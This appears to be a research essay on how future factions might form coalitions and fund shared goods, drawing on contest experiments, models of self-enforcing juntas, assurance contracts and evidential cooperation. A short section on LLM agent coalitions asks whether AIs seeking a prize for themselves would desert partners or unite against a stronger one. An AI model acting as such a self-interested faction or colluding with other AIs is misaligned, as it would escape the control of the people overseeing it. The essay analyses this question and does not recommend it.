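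Members of larger groups can expect to gain less when the prize is fully private, because their smaller shares outweigh any improvement in the odds of winning, but more when it is fully public. A coalition that plans to divide galaxies therefore has reason to stop recruiting once it is strong enough to win, while one that wants to end animal suffering everywhere should welcome anyone who will help.

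### Alliances in the laboratory

In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2013), Herbst, Konrad and Morath tested the two-against-one contest on 231 people, most of them students, at the University of Munich. Three players competed for 450 tokens and paid for their effort whether they won or lost. Players A and B could form an alliance and split the prize equally. A computer decided whether they were allies in 15 rounds, and they voted on it in another 15. If their votes differed, the computer chose at random.

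Theory predicts that an alliance is worth no more than standing alone, so the researchers added a 5-token fee to one of the options to make players think about their choice. Alliances received 62.6% of votes when the fee applied to standing alone and 49.3% when it applied to the alliance. People were therefore willing to pay for an alliance about half the time, even though theory predicts no benefit from doing so.

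They also spent more on their alliances than the 25 tokens each that the theory predicts. With experience, players spent an average of 51.9 tokens when the computer had imposed the alliance and 62.9 when it resulted from a vote. Alliances won nearly half their contests instead of the predicted third.

Chosen alliances did not do better than imposed ones. Their members spent more, but the lone player also spent more against them, so chosen alliances won about as often as imposed ones (48.2% of the time, compared with 47.3%). Their members also earned less (40.4 tokens each, compared with 46.8).

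Players who spent the most when fighting alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. They had good reason to avoid one, because their partners tended to spend less than they did. A player who had voted against an alliance and ended up in one anyway spent 87.4 tokens on average, while the partner who had wanted it spent 49.6. In the version published in 2015, Herbst and colleagues likewise conclude that weakly motivated players want allies and strongly motivated players prefer to stand alone.

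This is a warning for factions that choose partners by how keen they are to join. The experiment's rules favoured alliances in one respect, though. They guaranteed an equal split of the prize, so no player had to worry that an ally would try to take all of it after they won.

### Who would be next

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups such as juntas, whose members can remove each other by force and cannot make binding promises. In the model, any subgroup with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. The remaining members share the prize in proportion to their power. A coalition is self-enforcing if every subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would then be at risk of a further purge.

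Suppose three factions have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can remove the third, as in the example with the empty core. But if 3 and 4 remove 5, then 4, being stronger, removes 3. If 4 and 5 remove 3, then 5 removes 4. The weaker member of any pair foresees this and refuses to take part. All three survive because each of the two weaker factions needs a third party to protect it from a stronger partner.

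If a fourth faction with a power of 10 is added, the other three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove it, and they know they will be safe from each other afterwards. The strong faction cannot save itself by offering one of them a better deal. If it joined with the faction that has a power of 5 to remove the other two, it would then be strong enough to remove that partner as well, so nobody would believe its promises.

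In this model, the newcomer might survive by giving up enough power that it no longer frightens everyone. If it visibly and permanently cut its power from 10 to 4.5, it could join the factions with 3 and 4 to remove the one with 5. The factions with 3 and 4 would rather do that than remove the newcomer, because each would get a larger share of a coalition whose total power was 11.5 instead of 12.

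By the same logic, if factions are almost but not exactly equal in strength, only coalitions of certain sizes can last. Two factions cannot coexist, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three can, but in a group of four, three can safely expel the fourth. Continuing this reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each size is twice the previous one plus one. A coalition of 1,023 could therefore last, but if there were only 1,000 factions, 511 of them would expel the other 489.

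Real factions are unlikely to behave this precisely. The pattern depends on the stronger side always winning, however small its advantage, and losing nothing in the fight. Losses from fighting can easily change who is safe. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, suppose removing 3 would destroy only a tenth of the prize, but a war between 4 and 5 would destroy half of what was left. If 4 and 5 removed 3, their shares would rise from 33% and 42% to 40% and 50%. Turning on 4 would then leave 5 with only 45%, so their coalition would hold and 3 would no longer be safe.

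Binding contracts would also remove that protection. Factions 3 and 4 could sign an unbreakable agreement to expel 5 and never attack each other, but 5 could offer either of them a better deal before they signed, which brings back the endless cycle of offers. Unbreakable contracts help two factions avoid a war, but with three or more factions they can also make it easier for some to gang up on another.

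Relations between states provide some evidence about when coalitions form. Studies cited by Herbst and colleagues find that states are more likely to form alliances when they share more rivals, are closer in power and have similar political systems. States may prefer partners of similar strength because they fear a much stronger ally. Those with similar political systems may value a shared victory nearly as much as winning alone, but they may also be alike in other ways that make alliances easier.

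### Many weak factions against a strong one

Seven weak factions, each with a power of about 1, are together slightly stronger than a single faction with a power of 6. But the strong faction wins if just one of the seven joins it.

If nobody can make binding promises, the seven weak factions can remove the strong one without expecting a purge afterwards, because seven is one of the safe sizes. None of them would join the strong faction, because it could then remove its new partner. Five weak factions could also defeat a rival with a power of 4.5, but they would probably leave it alone. Once it was gone, three of them could expel the other two, so those two would have good reason to keep the rival as a counterweight.

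If promises are binding, the strong faction does much better. The seven weak factions might agree to take everything and split it equally, for about 14% each, but the strong faction can then offer one of them 30% to change sides and keep 70%. If the factions join a coalition one at a time, the strong faction's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one in every order except those in which it arrives first or last. Its Shapley value is therefore 75% of the prize, although it has only 46% of the power, and each weak faction's is only 3.6%. A deal among all eight is in the core only if fighting would destroy at least 46% of the prize (calculated in the same way as for three factions).

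The weak factions could avoid this by committing to each other before the strong one makes any offers. If they merge into a single faction with a power of 7, the strong one has no one left to bribe, and each weak faction can expect 14% instead of 3.6%. They might put their weapons under a joint command that no member can leave, or build one agent to act for all of them, as the two nations in Critch's example do. The strong faction has an equally good reason to approach one of them early.

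Pooling bargaining power is easiest for factions that want little. Tomasik suggests that egoists, each of whom wants an immortal copy of herself, could bargain as a unit. This would avoid separate negotiations with each egoist and work much like a group insurance plan, with better cover for more powerful members. Suppose a billion egoists together have a 10% chance of winning a war, and a millionth of the universe would satisfy them all. A rival who values resources linearly would gain almost 10% of the universe in expectation by granting their request. If they negotiated one by one, each would have only a one in ten billion chance of winning, and the rival could safely ignore any of them.

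Such a group is also hard to split, because an egoist who already expects everything she wants has no use for a bribe. The rival could more easily exploit her by delaying, or by promising the group a deal it did not intend to keep.

Pooling can backfire when a coalition has to fight for victory and its members plan to divide the prize. In the top left corner of the table from Esteban and Ray's model, nine allies have only a 10% chance against a single rival. But Esteban and Ray argue that the burden of effort usually rises more steeply for poor groups, because they have more trouble borrowing and they contribute more of their time, which is limited for everyone. On this view, the factions that most need to pool are also those for which a large coalition works best. The argument is about lobbying by citizens, and it applies to factions in space only if weak ones would similarly have to give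 up things they badly need.

Weak factions may also each wait for the others to act. Suppose that any two members of a group can secure a prize worth 1 to every member, and that contributing costs a member 0.3. In a group of two, both can contribute and be sure of success. In a group of three, the best they can do without deciding who should contribute is for each to contribute about 82% of the time, which succeeds 91% of the time. In a group of ten, each contributes about 20% of the time and the group succeeds 63% of the time (calculated for this example). In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña prove that this decline occurs whenever the number of contributors needed is fixed and greater than one.

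A group can solve this problem by naming its contributors in advance, or by having a few members who care enough to act whatever the rest do. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that a larger group is more likely to contain such a critical mass of keen and well-resourced members, especially if its members differ a lot from each other. Larger size helps only if the resources needed to succeed do not rise much with the number of people who share the benefit. Stopping one dangerous neighbour might meet that condition, since it takes the same force however many factions benefit, but giving every member its own galaxy would not.

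### Coalitions of AI agents

Researchers have only begun to study how AI systems form coalitions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that most work on how language models play strategic games involves only two players, and that studies with more players often include only three. It proposes a formal model in which agents with different abilities choose which group to join, and a five-step procedure for making the choice. Such a procedure may help agents form stable groups, but it makes it harder to tell how they would behave without it.

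*Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates negotiations between political parties and compares the resulting agreement with the one the real parties adopted. According to the paper, developers usually train language models to be neutral and agreeable, so the models make poor partisans, and when several of them debate they tend to conform and favour the dominant party. The project therefore adds training that keeps each agent loyal to its party's programme.

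It is doubtful that either kind of agent behaves as factions with real goals would. Agreeable models may make coalitions look easier to form and keep than they are, while models trained to be loyal mainly show the effects of that training. Neither experiment is good evidence about whether an AI that wanted the prize for itself would desert its partners for a better offer, or whether a group of AIs would unite against a stronger one.

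## Paying for goals that everyone shares a little

Allies do best when they want the same future. Factions rarely agree on everything, but many might share some goal, even if each cares far more about its own projects.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, or with something that all of them value, such as societies of happy people. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000, a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and other people's copies at nothing. If everyone makes copies, each gets 1,000, but if everyone makes the shared good, each gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much, because each values all million galaxies of it.

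Suppose returns are linear, and let *r* be the value of a person's private good divided by the value of the shared good, here 1,000. If *N* people each move one unit of resources from private goods to the shared one, each loses *r* and gains *N*. This multiplies each person's value by *N*/*r*, which leaves them better off if *N* is greater than *r*. A thousand people would break even, and five hundred would lose half of the value they had.

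Unlike a hybrid good, the shared good can still be worth funding when it is a thousand times worse than each person's favourite, and new participants who value it do not make it worse for the others. Selfishness also matters less than one might expect. Someone who values their own copies 900,000 times as much as the shared good still gains 11% if all million people switch to it.

Forethought calls such a thing a moral public good: many people want it to exist for its own sake, and it benefits all of them whoever pays. The name comes from Christiano's post *Moral public goods*, which describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant than about himself. Giving a peasant a dollar is therefore worth one cent to a noble. If all thousand nobles give a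 dollar, each gives up $1 for a result he values at $10.

The economist Milton Friedman made the same point about poverty relief in 1962. Christiano was arguing against a book in which Friedman's son David claims that donations can help the poor as well as taxes can.

### Getting people to pay

The trouble is that each person would rather let the others pay. If one owner goes back to making copies, they gain 1,000 and lose only 1, for the one missing galaxy of the shared good:

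| One person's choice | Everyone else makes the shared good | Everyone else makes copies |
|---|---|---|
| Make the shared good | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Make copies | 1,000,999 | 1,000 |

Each person gets 999 more by making copies, whatever the others do, so without some further arrangement they all make copies and get 1,000 each. But 999 is small compared with the million at stake. If one person's refusal had more than about a one in a thousand chance of making the whole deal fail, that person would do better to contribute.

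Governments solve the problem by making payment compulsory. People can vote for a tax that none of them would pay voluntarily, and Forethought notes that this is how people have historically funded public goods on a large scale. Charging users is not an option here, because people who don't pay can still be glad that a galaxy of happy people exists. A harbour, by contrast, can help pay for a lighthouse by charging the ships that enter.

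Social norms are a second possibility, since people also contribute to win praise or to live up to their idea of themselves. Forethought doubts that norms would be enough. Social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, which would barely reach the break-even point when *r* is 1,000. Norms may also favour arbitrary causes, and they are hard to renegotiate if they are too demanding.

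Christiano thinks that people give small sums to fight poverty for much the same reason that they chip in for a local park, as their part of a joint project. A commenter on his post replied that if people really wanted to reduce poverty, governments would try much harder to coordinate their foreign aid, so the giving must be mostly about seeming good. The commenter later admitted to having forgotten the World Bank. Either account could explain why most people give a little, but neither is evidence that norms alone would persuade anyone to give up most of a galaxy.

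The third remedy is a voluntary contract, such as an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, every signature is decisive, so it is in everyone's interest to sign. But one stubborn or confused person can block the deal for a million others. If the contract requires only 90% of people to sign, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them.

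Forethought models the 90% version with everyone deciding at once. If everyone signs with the same probability, signing and refusing must be equally attractive at that probability. With 1,000 people and an *r* of 100, the probability is about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time, even though it would give each signer nine times what they pay.

The same method gives these results for an *r* of 1,000 (calculated here with a normal approximation, except for the first row):

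| Number of people | Gain for each unit paid, if the contract takes effect | Chance that it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | Below 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 35% |
| 1 million | 900 | 81% |
| 10 million | 9,000 | 95% |

So a contract would probably work for the million galaxy owners, but it needs far more people than a tax does. The gain grows in proportion to *N*, while the chance that one signature is decisive shrinks with the square root of *N*. A contract therefore needs about 0.17*r*² people for an even chance of success, or 175,000 when *r* is 1,000. If *r* were 5 billion, a tax would be worthwhile with just over 5 billion people, but a contract would need about 4 billion billion. A contract also always has another equilibrium, in which nobody signs because nobody expects the others to.

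Forethought considers several improvements. Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but people still free-ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them. Matching donations requires outside money. A 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato rules out a guarantee that everyone will contribute, but only for some single-round mechanisms. Contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has spent less time on them.

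The paper's deeper concern is that people could change their own values. Doing so can make a promise believable, but it could also let them avoid making one. Someone who expects such a contract could stop caring about the shared good before anyone offers it. They would then predictably refuse to sign, so the designer would leave them out of the contract, and they would get something their original values favored without paying for it. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The designer could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, but this would require a reliable history of their values, and people might rush to change them before the designer made the commitment.

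### Many owners, one treasury

The number of people who hold resources matters because each additional contributor to a shared good increases what the others get for each dollar they contribute. Forethought shows this by adding a shared good to its budget of basics (worth √*x* for *x* dollars) and copies (worth 0.025 per dollar). Each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good gives everyone five trillionths of a unit of value, so a dollar spent on copies is worth 5 billion times as much to the person spending it.

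| Who controls $100 trillion | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When all 10 billion people coordinate, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which that person values at 0.05. That is twice what they would get from spending the dollar on copies, so everyone stops buying copies and cuts their spending on basics from $400 to $100. Each person's total value rises from 260 to 505 (calculated from the formula). With only 4 billion people, the shared good would get nothing.

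Forethought thinks that values of *r* in the thousands or millions are quite plausible, and that values in the billions are somewhat plausible. It therefore favours spreading power among many people while keeping one government, or a few, that can tax everyone to fund goods they vote for.

Spreading power without coordination can be worse than not spreading it. Suppose each person gets √*x* of value from spending *x* on their own projects and half of √*g* from the total *g* spent on the shared good, so both have diminishing returns. By Forethought's formulas, a dictator would spend 20% of all resources on the shared good, because each further bit of spending on private projects adds less value. A hundred people who divided the same resources would spend only 0.25% on it without coordination and 96% with it.

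A dictator can even contribute more to the shared good than people who coordinate. If there are 1,000 units of resources and each person wants one for themselves before anything else, a dictator leaves 999 for the shared good, while a hundred people leave 900.

When people are divided among many governments, the governments can free-ride on each other. If the million galaxy owners lived in 2,000 independent states of 500 people each, even a state that taxed its citizens in the way that was best for them would spend the revenue on copies, because 500 is less than 1,000. Christiano makes a similar point about aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each government acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer that the governments jointly commit to sending 50%.

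A single treasury has dangers too. A government strong enough to tax a million galaxies might also be strong enough to seize them, and the first row of the table would then apply. Even without seizing anything, the government can neglect minorities. Suppose 600,000 of the owners share one goal, the other 400,000 share another, and neither group values the other's goal. If the majority spends everyone's taxes on its own goal, its members get 1,000,000 each. Members of the minority get nothing, but would have had 1,000 each without the tax.

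The government could instead make everyone pay but let each person choose which shared good to support. The majority would then get 600,000 each and the minority 400,000. Nobody would gain by pretending not to care, because they would have to pay anyway. Someone would still have to decide which goods counted as shared, because otherwise people would choose their own copies. The majority would also have a good reason to vote against the scheme.

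None of this makes a difference to people who spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, as many seem to do now. If everyone gives 10% to shared goals, those goals get 10% of all resources whether one person owns everything or a billion people share it, and whether or not they coordinate. Such people act as if they cared about how much they give rather than how much of the good exists. Forethought points out that a good like this is not really public, so pooling contributions gains nothing.

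### Cooperating with strangers who think alike

Unlike all these remedies, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld set out in 2017, does not require people who can reach each other. The argument for it starts with two identical computer programs that must each decide whether to help the other at some loss to itself. Neither can influence the other, but because they are identical, each can be sure that the other will make the same choice, so a program that helps will also receive help.

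If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason much as we do but are too far away to exchange signals with us. Someone who decides to contribute to a shared good would then have evidence that many of these agents are contributing too.

For example, take a dictator with an *r* of 1,000, who would normally make only copies of herself. Suppose that 10,000 rulers across the universe, including her, will all choose alike, and that all of them value the shared good wherever it exists. Only she and four others want copies of her. If she chooses copies, she can expect five rulers to make something she values at 1,000, for a total of 5,000. If she chooses the shared good, she can expect all 10,000 to make something she values at 1, for a total of 10,000, so she should choose the shared good.

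She cannot free-ride, because if she keeps her resources for herself, she should expect the others to do the same. Power on Earth also does not need to be widely spread, since her partners are elsewhere. This is why Forethought finds the idea so attractive. It suggests that if a person's private wants are rare enough, each dollar they give could be accompanied by more than 10³⁰ dollars of spending on the shared good.

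The argument depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects matter. The dictator's choice changes nothing in distant galaxies, so on the causal view she gains 999 by making copies, just like the free-rider in the first table. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which defends this kind of cooperation, acknowledges that causal decision theory has a lot of academic support.

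It adds that someone who is unsure which theory is right might still cooperate, because far more is at stake if the evidential theory is true. That seems a weak reason for anyone who thinks the evidential theory is almost certainly false, and the FAQ also expresses discomfort with this argument.

Even if the evidential theory is correct, the dictator's decision depends on which rulers choose as she does. If 20 of the 10,000 rulers, rather than five, wanted copies of her, copies would be worth 20,000 to her and she should make them. A larger universe would not change this, because it would contain more rulers of both kinds.

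*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model in which agents' choices are linked much more closely to those of agents who share their values than to those of other agents. Suppose the dictator's choice raises the chance that each of the 9,995 other rulers pays for the shared good by only 1 percentage point, while the five rulers with her values still choose exactly alike. Her payment is then associated with only about 105 units of the shared good, far less than the 5,000 she could expect from copies. Writers at Forethought disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are linked.

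An agent also has to know what its distant partners want. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the theory but argues that people cannot act on it without knowing which values their counterparts hold, in what proportions, and what would promote those values. A good that all the partners were known to value would avoid much of this difficulty, but nobody has had contact with them to confirm that they value the same thing.

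Subgroups could also undermine the arrangement. Treutlein shows that some agents may do better by cooperating only among themselves, and that when two agents' cooperation harms a third, there may be no stable compromise that improves on everyone acting alone. This kind of cooperation could be enormously important, but no faction could safely rely on it instead of a treasury.

### What people turn out to share

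People whose values converge completely will fund the same things without any deal, while people with no values in common have nothing to fund together. Between these extremes, the best deal for each person may not involve the most widely shared good. In an example from Forethought, there are 10 billion people, of whom a billion are nationalists of the same country. Each nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of themselves, 0.01 if it benefits the nation and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that all humanity values. If every nationalist contributes a unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to each of them. If all 10 billion people contribute a unit to the good that everyone values, the total is worth only 1 million to each nationalist, so the nationalists fund the nation instead.

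Even something all humans value might be far from the best use of a galaxy. For example, people may care most about minds like their own, even though other kinds of mind could be much happier with the same resources.

Coordination can also direct many more resources to a bad shared goal. A large group might agree on little except that wrongdoers deserve terrible punishments, or that most of space should stay empty, and then devote nearly everything to that goal even though no member cares about it very much. Coordinating on one goal also gives anyone who wants to threaten the group a single target that all its members care about. Forethought doubts that such harms will usually outweigh the gains, because few people's values are directly opposed.

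The deep ecologists and the animal welfarists are an exception. Suppose that 600,000 of the million galaxy owners are ecologists who each care mostly about copies of themselves. Without coordinating, they make copies, which the welfarists do not mind. If they coordinate, they fill their 600,000 galaxies with wild animals instead, which the welfarists consider worse.
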